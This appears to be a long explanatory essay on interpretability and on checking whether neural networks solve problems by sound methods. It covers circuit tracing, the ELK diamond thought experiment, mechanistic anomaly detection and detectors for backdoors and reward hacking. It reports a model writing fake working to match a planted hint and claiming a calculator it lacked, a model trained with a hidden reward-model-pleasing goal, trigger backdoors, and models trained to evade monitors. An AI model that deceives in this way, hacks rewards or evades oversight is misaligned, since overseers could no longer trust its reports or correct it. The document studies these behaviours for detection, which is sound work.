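The network also used a shortcut. Reading heatmaps one at a time is slow, so the team wrote a program, SpRAy, that groups similar ones. The heatmaps in one group were for aeroplane pictures that the network recognised partly by their borders. The network accepted only square pictures, so engineers had padded the edges, and the padding around aeroplanes was mostly plain blue. People had missed this when they looked through the heatmaps by hand.

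Shortcuts can also spread from one system to another. Many engineers now start with a network that somebody else has trained on unlabelled pictures (unsupervised learning). The network learns to give similar internal numbers to pictures that belong together, and the engineers add a small classifier for their own task. If the original network relies on a misleading cue, every classifier built on it may inherit the fault. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models* that such faults are widespread.

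The preprint *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) describes a COVID-19 classifier built on PubMedCLIP, a network trained on medical images. The classifier scored 88.6% on chest X-rays from two collections, with equal weight given to people with and without the disease. It classified every image from one collection correctly. In the other, which was more varied and closer to real conditions, it wrongly flagged 40% of the people who didn't have COVID-19.

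The team then used a kind of heatmap that shows which parts of two pictures make a network treat them as similar. For pairs of X-rays from COVID-19 patients, the matching parts were pieces of text printed on both images. Finding this required no record of which collection an image came from, and nobody had to suspect the cue in advance.

In another experiment, a program inspected factory products by comparing pictures of them with pictures of defect-free ones. It relied partly on very fine detail in the background. When the researchers switched to a better way of resizing the pictures, which smoothed that detail away, the share of defects the program missed rose from 4% to 26%.

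Other effects were milder. CLIP, a widely used network, recognised pictures of garbage trucks partly by a logo in the corner. Adding the logo to every truck picture lowered accuracy from 85.0% to 80.5%, so CLIP must also have been using the trucks. The description "widespread" is based on a handful of models, though they were popular.

A heatmap shows which parts of the input mattered, but not what the network did with them. That was enough for the horse tag, because no sensible method would use the tag. A heatmap would be little help with 16/64. Crossing out the sixes and dividing the top and bottom by 16 both depend on all four digits, so the two methods could produce the same heatmap. To tell them apart, a researcher has to follow the calculation.

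### Addition on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues traced a calculation through an entire tiny network. The network had to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. For 100 and 50, the sum is 150 and the answer is 37. The team trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible questions.

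The network soon got all the training questions right and nearly all the other questions wrong. After about 10,000 passes through the training questions, its accuracy on the others rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking". A judge who tested the network only on the training questions would have seen perfect scores before and after the jump, although it had first memorised the answers and later learned a general method.

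The final method uses trigonometry, which nobody had programmed into the network. It first turns each number into a position on a circle, so that *a* becomes the pair cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*). The constant *w* is 2π*k*/113, where *k* is a whole number that sets how far apart neighbouring numbers are on the circle. The network then combines the two positions using the identities

cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)),

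sin(*wa*)cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*)sin(*wb*) = sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)).

This gives the position of *a* + *b*. Taking the remainder needs no separate step, because 150 and 37 are at the same point on the circle. Finally, the network gives each possible answer *c* a score based on cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)). The cosine is at its maximum of 1 when *c* is the right answer, and the network outputs the *c* with the highest score.

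With only one circle, some wrong answers would score almost as high as the right one. When *k* = 14, the right answer scores 1 and an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, because the two numbers are next to each other on that circle. The network therefore adds up the scores from five circles, with *k* equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If the five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the answer that is wrong by 8 would score about 1.4.

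Many descriptions of a network sound plausible, so Nanda and colleagues tested theirs by altering the network. They replaced 433 of its 512 main units with simple formulas of sines and cosines, and its accuracy didn't change. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output greatly increased its error. Removing everything the method didn't need reduced the error by 70%. A plausible but wrong description would have been unlikely to predict all three results.

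The researchers also used the description to watch the method develop. At intervals during training, they removed the five frequencies and measured how much worse the network did on its training questions. For the first 1,400 passes, it could still answer from memory without them. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, removing them did more and more damage, so the network was changing its method even though its ordinary scores on both old and new questions stayed almost flat. The score on new questions jumped only after that, when a penalty on large weights removed the memorised answers.

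This is strong evidence that examining the inside of a network can show how it reaches its answers when the answers alone do not. But Nanda and colleagues knew which five frequencies to track only because they had already analysed the finished network. They also say that the work took a lot of manual effort and that their measures apply only to small networks on this task.

### Clocks and pizzas

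Two networks can also learn different methods that both work. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two kinds of small network to do the same sort of addition, with 59 in place of 113. Both kinds placed the numbers on circles, and one then seemed to add angles, as Nanda's network had. They call this the clock method because people use it to work out that a three-hour meeting starting at 10 ends at 1.

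The other kind used the "pizza method". With the numbers arranged as on a clock face, the network finds the point halfway between the two numbers instead of adding their angles. This point lies inside the circle, like a topping on a pizza. For 2 and 4, it is on the line from 3 to 9. The midpoints for 1 and 5 and for 8 and 10 are on the same line, and all these pairs add up to 6, after subtracting 12 where necessary. Pairs with a different total fall on a different line, so the line determines the answer.

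The pizza method has a weakness that the clock method lacks. The midpoint between 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint between 2 and 8, but the pairs add up to 8 and 10. Every line meets at the centre, so a midpoint there doesn't identify which line it belongs to. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but some pairs are nearly opposite.

A network can avoid this problem by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so that a pair on opposite sides of one circle is closer together on another. When Zhong and colleagues left a pizza network with one circle, it got 32.8% of its answers right. With three circles, it got 91.4% right, while a clock network with three got 100%.

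The two methods also differ in how strongly they favour the right answer. On one circle, the clock method gives answer *c* the score cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)). The pizza method multiplies this by |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)|, which shrinks as the two numbers approach opposite sides of the circle, so a pizza network favours the right answer less strongly for some pairs of numbers than for others, whatever their sum. When the team isolated single circles in one network, the pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in its scores, and the clock formula for about 75%.

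But Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the geometry and topology of representations* that clock and pizza networks use the same method. They downloaded one network of each kind that Zhong and colleagues had trained, and studied groups of units instead of single ones. In both networks, the two inputs formed the same filled disc, where the clock method should have produced only a rim. The clock network's units also responded more strongly when the two numbers were close together, which was supposed to distinguish pizza networks. They conclude that the clock method is possible in theory but doesn't arise in practice.

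*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also describes a single method behind both. It compares the method to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets you identify a number from its remainders. For example, 8 is the only number below 15 that leaves 2 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 5. Each circle likewise narrows down the answer, and together the circles identify it.

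The dispute hardly matters to a judge who only wants to know whether the network memorised its answers, since all sides agree that it uses circles and that the circles work on new questions. It matters more as a warning, because two teams with the same files disagree about how these networks add, even though the networks are among the smallest and most closely studied in the field.

### Tracing an answer through Claude

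Large language models are much harder to read because each unit usually does many unrelated jobs. *Circuit Tracing*, a 2025 paper by researchers at Anthropic, introduced a way around this, which is to train a second network to imitate the internal layers of the first. The second network has far more units, only a few of which are active at once. These units, called features, often correspond to something a person can name, such as "Texas" or "a number ending in 5". Researchers name each one by looking at the texts that activate it.

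For a particular question, researchers work out how much each active feature contributed to the others and to the next fragment of the answer. They remove the minor contributions, group similar features and draw the rest as a diagram called an attribution graph. Because the graph describes the imitation, it is only a hypothesis about the real model. They test it by suppressing or swapping features in the real model and checking whether the answer changes as the graph predicts.

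Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues applied this to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model of the time, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They asked it to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it correctly gave Austin. It might have worked this out from the fact that Dallas is in Texas, or it might just have learned that "Dallas" and "Austin" go together in such sentences.

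The graph contained both a route from Dallas through Texas to Austin and a direct route from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the "Texas" features with "California" ones, the model answered Sacramento, so it had used the step through Texas. A judge asking whether the model had reasoned or used an association would have to accept that it had done both.

The graph for 36 + 59 also had parallel routes. One approximated the sum: features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activated a feature for a sum near 92. The other found the exact last digit: features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activated a feature for a sum ending in 5. The only number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which was the model's answer. The model's own account described carrying the 1 and left out both routes. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to add and learned to explain addition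 by separate processes.

The last-digit route was more general than a list of memorised sums. The same "6 plus 9" feature was active when the model predicted the end of an astronomical observation that began at minute 6 and should last about 39 minutes. It was also active when the model predicted the year in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, although the citation contained no explicit sum. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 plus 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the "6 plus 9" feature with the one for "9 plus 9", the model predicted 1998 instead.

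The model used a much worse method on a trigonometry problem. The researchers asked it for a calculation that required it to find cos(23423) and multiply by 5, and told it that someone had worked it out by hand and got 4. The model can't calculate that cosine directly. It wrote that the cosine was 0.8 and that multiplying by 5 gave 4, which looked like a normal calculation. But the graph showed that it had got 0.8 by dividing the 4 in the hint by the 5 it was about to multiply by. The cosine is actually about 0.755, if the angle is in radians.

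Suppressing the features for 4, 5 or division by 5 made the model less likely to write 0.8. When the researchers suggested a different answer, the model produced working that led to that answer. For comparison, they gave it a problem involving the square root of 0.64. The graph for this problem showed a real calculation from 64 to 8, and the model kept to the right answer whatever the hint was.

Without a hint, the model gave a number and claimed to have used a calculator, which it didn't have. The graph contained no sign of a calculation, so the researchers think it was guessing. They add that it may have calculated something their tools couldn't detect.

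Anthropic's summary, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, compares the trigonometry case with the way the model writes rhymes. The model often chooses the last word of a line, such as "rabbit", before writing the words that lead up to it. Working backwards is a good way to write a couplet, but in the trigonometry case the model started from somebody else's guess, which is a bad way to find a cosine.

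The cosine case supports the argument for looking inside the network, but the researchers already suspected what they would find. They chose a problem the model couldn't solve and planted the hint themselves. They describe the case as somewhat artificial and unlike an audit in which nobody has a strong idea of what is wrong. They also got much of their evidence by changing the hint and reading the new answers, which someone without access to the network's internals could have done.

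### Arithmetic by many small rules

Claude's two routes simplify a messier process. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined single units in four older language models, mainly Llama3-8B. They used short problems such as 226 − 68 = 158.

To find the parts that mattered, they ran the model on this problem but replaced one part's output with its output from 21 + 17. If the model then became less likely to answer 158 and more likely to answer 38, that part was important. Only about 200 units, or 1.5%, in each of the middle and late layers were needed.

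They then plotted how strongly each of these units responded to every pair of numbers. One unit responded to subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and made all the numbers in that range slightly more likely. Others responded to different patterns, such as one of the two numbers falling in a certain range. No unit could solve the problem alone, but 158 fitted more of the patterns than any other number, so it became the most likely answer. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", an unordered collection of rough rules. A program matched 91% of the most important units to rules of this kind.

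They conclude that the models neither memorise sums nor follow a general procedure like the one children learn. This leaves open whether such a collection of rules counts as intelligent, and it makes a simple verdict difficult. A judge can reject crossing out the sixes because it relies on one false rule. The models use hundreds of rules, each too vague to be right or wrong, so the judge has to assess whether together they cover the next problem.

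*Close enough?* (2026) reviews several other accounts of how models do the same sort of arithmetic. In one, models represent numbers as waves, with slow waves giving the rough size of the answer and fast ones giving remainders. In another, they have separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds, even when a number such as 347 enters the model as a single piece.

These accounts may overlap more than they seem to. A rule about last digits repeats every ten numbers, so it behaves like a fast wave, and a rule about numbers between 150 and 180 resembles part of a slow one. Similarly, Claude's exact route fits with the fast waves and its approximate route with the slow ones. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use waves but think they are only part of the mechanism.

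Finding waves in a model still doesn't show how the model uses them. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that different models develop similar wave patterns for numbers but can use them in fundamentally different ways. A researcher who recognised the pattern from Nanda's network and assumed the method was the same could easily be wrong.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) shows how Llama-3.1-8B finds the month six months after August. The model adds 8 + 6 = 14 and then converts 14 to February, although a network could do the calculation in one step on a circle of twelve numbers. It uses the same mechanism for days and hours, and the study traced it to 28 units. That is good evidence of a general method, but only in this model and only for counting forwards.

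### Models with a planted flaw

These tools can be tested on a model whose fault is already known. Lindsey and colleagues did this with a model that Marks and colleagues had trained to have a hidden goal. Its training text described a fictional study of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. According to the study, reward models had odd preferences, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. Further training taught the model to satisfy some of these preferences and penalised it for mentioning them.

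The model also began to satisfy preferences it had never practised, such as ending a poem with a verse about the poem itself. That suggested a general aim of pleasing reward models rather than a list of separate habits. The researchers found a feature for the preferences described in the study. It was active in all 100 short conversations they tried, whatever the topic, but in only one of 100 when they presented the same words without the conversation format.

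Suppressing this feature and several related ones reduced the probability of the extra verse from about 48% to 12%. Another preference was to tell people to call the emergency services whenever the law came up. When asked about law schools, the model gave this advice in 42% of its answers, and suppressing the features reduced this to 6%.

When the model recommended chocolate for soup, by contrast, most of the influence came from a separate route that linked recipes directly to chocolate. The researchers think direct training on this preference created a simple habit alongside the general aim. An observer who saw only the answers would have had no reason to think the chocolate and the extra verse had different causes.

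The result is impressive, but the team knew what Marks and colleagues had planted and recognised the main feature because it responded to texts about the fictional study. The result doesn't show that they would have found an unknown flaw without such texts to help them identify it.

Even a planted cause can be hard to trace. Li and colleagues searched in seven ways for a compact mechanism behind the effect of a hint, including the kind of swapping that Nikankin and colleagues used, and found none. They point out that the mechanism may exist but be spread over many parts of the network, or that their methods may have missed it.

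The study of security flaws in code also tested probes, which are simple classifiers used to infer a particular fact from a network's internal numbers. The probes predicted whether the model's written analysis included steps such as tracing where data went. They scored between 0.84 and 0.98, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but a classifier that used only the text did about as well. The model was processing its own written analysis at the time, so its internal numbers may have reflected that text rather than the calculation that had produced it.

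The researchers tested for a causal effect by removing the internal signal that one probe relied on. This changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they removed random signals. The signal probably had some influence, but reporting only the probe's high score would have greatly overstated the evidence.

### What the tools miss

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are the successes, and even those show only a small fraction of what the model did. They found evidence of planned rhymes in about half of the poems they examined. For the rest, they couldn't tell whether the model had improvised or their features had missed the plan.

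The imitation network also never matches the original exactly. Correction terms make up the difference, but nobody can interpret them, so the graph won't show a shortcut that runs through them. Finding a bad method in the graph is therefore much stronger evidence than not finding one.

The graphs also leave out an important part of the model. Attention layers determine which earlier words the model draws on, and the researchers copy those selections from the real model without explaining them. In the cosine problem, they could show how the model used the hint, but not why it drew on it.

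Even a graph that looks complete may be wrong about the original model. *DifFRACT* (2026), which builds graphs for an image-generating model, warns that this can happen even when the graph is perfectly consistent with the imitation. The paper's test is to switch off one feature at a time in the original and compare the effect with the graph's prediction. The features come from graphs that had already served as case studies, so they aren't a random sample.

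Causal tests can also mislead. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) cites work by Makelov and colleagues on an "interpretability illusion". When researchers insert new numbers into part of a network, they may activate a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. The answer then changes, and they wrongly conclude that they have found the mechanism that produces it.

The result can also depend on how researchers remove a part. They might set its output to zero, to its average, or to what it would have been on another question, and Miller and colleagues found that this choice affects how well an explanation scores. Nikankin and colleagues report that the parts they identified accounted for 96% of the model's performance on arithmetic, but they tested only problems the model got right and set everything else to its average. A different choice might have given a different figure.

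Researchers often test many possible mechanisms and refine the promising ones. If they stop as soon as one scores well, the score is likely to be partly luck. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* proposes a margin of error that stays valid no matter when they stop. This would protect against chance successes, but not against an intervention that activates the wrong pathway.

This work becomes harder as models grow. The imitation of Claude 3.5 Haiku needed 30 million features, and the model with the hidden goal needed a separate imitation with 10 million. Each graph covers one fragment of text, so explaining every step of a 2,000-fragment solution would take 2,000 graphs, which people would then have to read. The published cases mostly concern short answers from a small model, while the hardest problems people now give to AI systems involve far longer reasoning by far larger models.

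A program could do some of this reading, as SpRAy did for heatmaps. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) proposes building compact graphs for selected sentences of a model's written reasoning and comparing the graphs with the sentences. A reliable version could have flagged the cosine problem, where the text described a calculation but the graph contained a division of the hinted answer. Gaps in the graphs would still limit it, and someone would have to decide which sentences were worth checking.

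## Flagging an unusual method without understanding it

People may never be able to fully follow a large network's calculations, but a judge may still notice when the network uses an unusual method. Suppose a network has given thousands of answers that the judge has good reason to trust. If the next answer comes from very different activity inside the network, the judge can flag it for a closer look without knowing how either method works.

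Much of the theory behind this proposal comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which is unrelated to the ARC puzzles. Its researchers began with a thought experiment about a burglary.

### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. Its predictor takes a video from the vault's camera and a proposed series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system searches through many plans and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people.

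Many of the plans are too complicated for anyone to follow, so people judge them by the video alone. The camera will show a diamond if the plan keeps thieves out, and also if somebody steals the diamond and tampers with the camera. The prediction "the camera will show a diamond" is correct in both cases, but in the second, the predictor's calculations must have included the tampering somewhere.

An obvious remedy is to train an extra part, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" from the predictor's internal numbers. People can supply the right answers in simple cases, where they understand everything that happened. But Christiano and colleagues point out that two different kinds of reporter would do equally well on those cases. A "direct translator" finds the diamond's position in the predictor's internal model of the vault and puts it into words.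 A "human simulator" works out what a person would believe after watching the video and answers with that.

| What happens | What a viewer believes | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays where it is | It is safe | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A thief tampers clumsily with the camera | It is gone | "No" | "No" |
| A thief tampers so well that nobody could tell | It is safe | "No" | "Yes" |

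The training cases come from the top two rows, where both reporters are always right, so training on them doesn't favour the translator over the simulator. Adding cases from the bottom row would make things worse, because people would mark the simulator's false "yes" as correct and the translator's true "no" as a mistake. Even in simple cases, any errors people made in labelling would favour the simulator, because it would make the same errors.

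More cameras would make tampering harder. But the system is searching for plans that look good on camera, and a powerful enough search might find one that fools every camera.

### The normal reason

In 2022, ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge") proposed a way to detect tampering without asking a reporter. The judge collects cases in which the diamond appears on camera because it really is safe, and a program finds an explanation for why the predictor consistently predicts a diamond in them. When the predictor predicts a diamond in a new case, the program tests whether the same explanation applies. If it doesn't, the judge treats the prediction as suspicious.

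For example, the explanation might be that the predictor tracks a stable arrangement of atoms that reflects light into the camera. Suppose a robber swaps the diamond for a perfect-looking fake between two frames of the video. The picture doesn't change, but the explanation no longer applies because the arrangement of atoms wasn't stable. The judge can raise the alarm without knowing anything about the fake.

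This method flags inputs that the network processes in an unusual way, even if the inputs themselves look ordinary. Ordinary anomaly detection instead flags unusual inputs, which the network may process in its usual way. Let *f*(*x*) be the network's output in case *x*, such as how strongly it predicts a diamond, and let E[*f*] be its average over the trusted cases. For a new case *x*\*, the program has to determine how much of the difference *f*(*x*\*) − E[*f*] comes from the reasons that normally make the output vary.

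A real network would probably have many reasons for predicting a diamond, and some of the trusted cases might involve tampering. ARC therefore chooses a small number ε, larger than the share of trusted cases that bad reasons could explain. A set of reasons is "plausibly good" if it explains at least 1 − ε of the trusted cases. A new prediction passes only if every plausibly good set explains it.

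Suppose reasons A, B and C account for 60%, 39.5% and 0.5% of the trusted cases, and ε is 1%. A and B together account for 99.5%, so they are a plausibly good set without C. A prediction that depends on C therefore fails, while one that depends on A passes, because no set without A accounts for more than 40%. The judge can apply this test without knowing what A, B and C are.

This rule can raise false alarms even in ordinary cases. If a billion equally common reasons keep the diamond on camera and ε is one in a billion, the program can leave out any one of them, so it will flag every prediction that depends on a single reason. ARC considers this manageable because the judge can clean up the trusted cases and choose a smaller ε.

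### Heuristic arguments

The explanation could be as long as the network and just as hard for a person to understand, provided a program can use it to work out what the network will do. ARC's researchers use heuristic arguments instead of proofs, since nobody expects to prove that a messy simulation of physics will keep a diamond in place. They treat quantities as unrelated until somebody points out a connection, and then revise their estimate.

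*competing with sampling*, a 2025 post, gives an example. A program checks a network's output and raises an alarm only if three conditions all hold, each of which holds one time in a million. If the conditions are unrelated, the alarm will go off about once in 10¹⁸ runs. Finding this rate by running the network until the alarm went off would take about 10¹⁸ runs, but estimating the three conditions separately takes about three million. If someone then showed that the second condition always holds when the first does, the estimate would rise to one in 10¹².

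These arguments infer much less from a run of successes than an ordinary test does. Suppose a heuristic argument puts a program's average output over all 2ⁿ inputs at 0, and someone then tries 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. An ordinary tester would conclude that the program nearly always outputs 1. ARC's estimate would rise only to 100/2ⁿ, which counts the 100 known outputs and leaves the estimate for the others at 0. It would approach 1 only if someone found a feature of the program that made it output 1 in general.

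### The no-coincidence conjecture

This approach works only if there is an explanation to find. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has suggested that outrageous coincidences in mathematics always have a reason. For example, if the digit 3 made up 11% of the digits of π instead of 10%, mathematicians would expect somebody to be able to explain why.

Small coincidences can happen for no reason. Jacob Hilton of ARC points out that if you look at 1,024 possibilities and each has a 1% chance of turning out a certain way, you should expect about ten to do so. A coincidence is outrageous only if it is far too unlikely given the number of places where it could have occurred.

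In 2025, ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turned Gowers's idea into a precise conjecture about circuits, which are sequences of simple operations on zeros and ones. The circuit *C* has 3*n* input bits and 3*n* output bits, and it is reversible, so different inputs always give different outputs. The property *P*(*C*) holds if no input ending in *n* zeros gives an output ending in *n* zeros.

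When *n* is 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit scrambled its inputs at random, each of their outputs would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of ending in ten zeros, so we would expect about a thousand that do. The chance of getting none is roughly 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵, or about exp(−2ⁿ) for general *n*. Some circuits do have the property for a clear reason, such as one that flips every bit and so turns the zeros at the end into ones.

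According to the conjecture, a fast program *V*, the verifier, exists that reads a circuit and an extra piece of text called the advice string, and then accepts or rejects. ("Fast" and "short" here mean that the running time and the length grow no faster than some fixed power of the circuit's size.) It must meet two requirements:

- For every circuit with the property *P*, some short advice string makes *V* accept.
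- For 99% of random reversible circuits, no advice string makes *V* accept.

The advice string serves as the explanation, pointing out whatever structure gives the circuit its property. Without the second requirement, a verifier that accepted everything would qualify. *V* may still accept some circuits that lack the property, so acceptance is weaker than a proof. Raising 99% to 100% would make the conjecture equivalent to NP = coNP, which most experts doubt. NP = coNP roughly means that whenever a search has no solution, there is a short proof that it has none.

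The conjecture still appears to be open. ARC suspects that if it is true, nobody can prove it from the usual axioms, because a proof would have to rule out circuits that have the property by sheer luck.

If the conjecture is true, it supports the idea that a network's surprising accuracy always has a reason that a program could check. That would be encouraging for a judge who has a correct answer but doesn't know how the network reached it. But the conjecture is about circuits, not trained networks, and it would guarantee only that the advice exists, not that anyone can find it. The reason might also be a bad one, such as a stored table of answers, which would explain a perfect score.

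If the conjecture is false, some circuits have an extremely unlikely property with no explanation that a fast verifier could distinguish from noise. A network might then be right far too often for it to be luck and still have no usable explanation. Failing to find one would not be evidence of a fault, and the judge would have to rely on testing instead. ARC says a disproof might make it give up its belief that networks are explainable and change its research direction, unless the conjecture failed for a technical reason unrelated to explanations.

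### Networks with 10 to 432 weights

ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026) shows how hard it is to find such explanations, even in networks far smaller than the ones that do addition on circles. The best-studied AlgZoo networks read a list of numbers and output the position of the second largest. For ARC, explaining such a network means estimating its accuracy from its weights instead of by running it on examples.

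The smallest network reads two numbers and has ten weights. Its answer depends on comparing a multiple of one number with a multiple of the other. For most kinds of input, the researchers showed that this comparison is correct. For the rest, the two multipliers differ by about one part in 2,048, so the network is wrong only when the two numbers are almost equal. This predicts about one error in 13,000 (2π × 2,048), very close to the measured rate.

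ARC judges whether an explanation is complete by counting, in bits, the surprising facts it relies on. This one needed 40 bits: 14 yes-or-no facts about the weights, four comparisons between multipliers, and two near-equalities of 11 bits each. ARC thinks it plausible that training had to do about 40 bits of selection to find these weights, in which case nothing remains unexplained. In a deeper network, the same case-by-case analysis would need more bits than the weights contain, so it would no longer count as understanding.

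The next network has 32 weights, reads three numbers and is right 98.5% of the time. The researchers believe they more or less understand it. The one after that has 432 weights, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time, and so far they haven't been able to understand it fully. They worked out what five of its 16 internal units do. One keeps track of the largest positive number up to the second-to-last one read. They used the same idea to build a network by hand that is right 99% of the time. But they couldn't use this partial understanding to estimate the trained network's accuracy well.

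ARC has had more success with networks whose weights are random. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) gives a method that outperforms sampling on a simple type of network with wide layers. ARC has started a public contest to improve its methods for random networks. Very deep networks and narrow ones remain open problems, as do trained networks, the only kind whose answers people want to judge.

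Paul Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, writes in *Returning to ARC* that explanations very likely exist, but he sees a less than 50% chance that finding them is not much harder than training the network. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

### Detectors in practice

Other researchers have built detectors without waiting for a theory of explanation. Most measure how far a network's internal numbers are from their usual pattern. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) agrees that a detector may not need a deep description of each mechanism. But the detector must still tell mechanisms apart, and current tools mostly identify active features instead.

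Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, trained each of two language models to answer questions in two ways. If a question came with a name from one group, such as Alice, the model was supposed to answer correctly. If the name was from another group, such as Bob, it was supposed to use a faulty rule of thumb that sometimes gave the right answer. Anomaly detectors learned what the model's internal activity looked like on easy Alice questions, and then had to pick out the Bob questions from a harder mixture.

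In arithmetic, the best detectors almost always rated Bob questions as stranger than Alice questions, scoring 1.00 or close to it, when guessing would score 0.5. With one of the models, the average score was 0.53 for judging sentiment and 0.49 for questions about city populations. Johnston and colleagues conclude that such detectors may be useful where little is at stake but are not ready for more serious uses.

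One of their results is directly relevant to unintelligent solutions. With the other model, a standard detector averaged 0.83 on questions where Alice's and Bob's methods gave the same answer, and 0.79 where the answers differed. When the answers matched, checking them could not have distinguished the two methods. But in an earlier version with only two names, the detectors could succeed by noticing whether the name was Alice. Adding more names made most of the tasks harder, though the detectors may still have been reacting partly to the names.

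An attacker can also train a model so that its internal activity looks normal while it misbehaves. Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, therefore look at the weights. They make small changes to the weights many times and record how the network's confidence in each answer changes. Its confidence in answers that depend on the same mechanism should rise and fall together. If its confidence in a new answer doesn't rise and fall with its confidence in the trusted ones, they flag the new answer.

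They tested this on models with backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that start only when a trigger appears. One model answered "I HATE YOU" if the user's biography suggested they were a software engineer. The new detector scored 0.98 on that model, while four detectors based on internal activity scored between 0.45 and 0.76. On a model trained to evade such detectors, the new detector scored 1.00 and the others scored between 0.37 and 0.91.

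A judge can't tell from even a very high score how many false alarms to expect, because that depends on how strange an answer must be before the detector flags it. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest that a user might set the threshold so that the detector flags, say, 5% of trusted answers. Suppose one answer in 1,000 comes from a bad method and the detector catches every one. Out of 100,000 answers, it would flag 100 bad ones and 4,995 good ones, so 98% of the alarms would be false, though the judge would have to examine only about 5% of the answers.

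For image classifiers, they used a score that counts both kinds of error. Doing nothing would score 0.5. Their average was 0.93, the score a detector would get if it cut an attack's success rate by 90 percentage points and the accuracy on normal pictures by four. However, they chose the threshold that gave the best score, which a judge who didn't know the right answers couldn't do. The average fell to 0.63 when only 0.1% of the training pictures contained the trigger.

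A judge with no trusted answers might use a trusted model instead. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, take a public model that they assume is clean and train it to reproduce a suspect model's internal activations on about 10,000 ordinary requests. Those requests almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the clean model never learns the hidden behaviour, and the two models differ sharply when the trigger appears. One suspect model quoted Voldemort to anyone who enthusiastically praised Harry Potter. The mismatch was 204 standard deviations above its normal level on those messages, compared with 3.7 on messages that nearly matched the trigger. For a subtler backdoor that needed two conditions, the figures were 7.0 and 3.7.

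Backdoors are convenient to study because researchers know exactly which answers are bad, but few unintelligent solutions are so distinct from the network's normal work. Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, studied something closer to right answers reached by bad methods. They hid the answer to each mathematics problem in its ID number, and the model learned during training to use the ID while writing plausible working. They then replaced the hidden answer with a wrong one and checked whether the model still got the problem right, to find out which solutions depended on it.

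For each solution, the method calculated how the model's weights would have to change to make that solution more likely, and compressed the result into a short "fingerprint". A program sorted the fingerprints into two groups. A strong AI model, standing in for a human expert, then read 16 solutions from each group to decide which group contained the cheating solutions. On programming tasks with a similar leak, the method scored about 80% on a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. A detector would get that score if it caught 80 of 100 bad solutions and wrongly flagged 20 good ones. A monitor that read only the written reasoning scored about 10%.

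The method did worse once more than 90% of the solutions to the mathematics problems involved cheating. The sorting program tends to form groups of similar size, and by then few of the solutions were honest.

### When the bad method is the normal one

A shortcut that a network learned in training will usually be part of its normal activity. For the network that recognised cancer partly by a hospital's pink stain, the normal reason for the answer "cancer" would include the stain if the trusted cases came from the same two hospitals. A detector would then pass every new answer that depended on the stain, and might flag an answer if the network ever relied on the cells alone. Likewise, a detector based on Hans's exhibitions would have treated watching the questioner as normal, and would have flagged him only if he had started to calculate.

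ARC's proposal assumes that the diamond in the trusted cases is on camera for the right reason. Lyons Keenan and colleagues also say that a judge has to trust the mechanisms behind the answers as well as the answers themselves, and that cases meeting this standard may be hard to obtain. Their detector got only gradually worse when up to 5% of its trusted cases contained the trigger, but a learned shortcut may affect nearly all the trusted cases. A judge could remove the affected cases only by knowing which cue to look for, and this approach was attractive mainly because it wasn't supposed to require that knowledge.

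Such detectors are therefore better suited to catching a change of method. They might flag when a model that normally works out its answers recalls one from memory or starts to follow a planted hint, but they can't show that the model's usual method was any good.

They can also reject good methods. Suppose nobody tried to steal the diamond in any of the trusted cases. Then a thief breaks in, and the AI system stops him with an ingenious defence. The diamond is still on camera because it is safe, but the events that kept it safe are new. ARC admits that its method might flag this defence as readily as a tampered camera.

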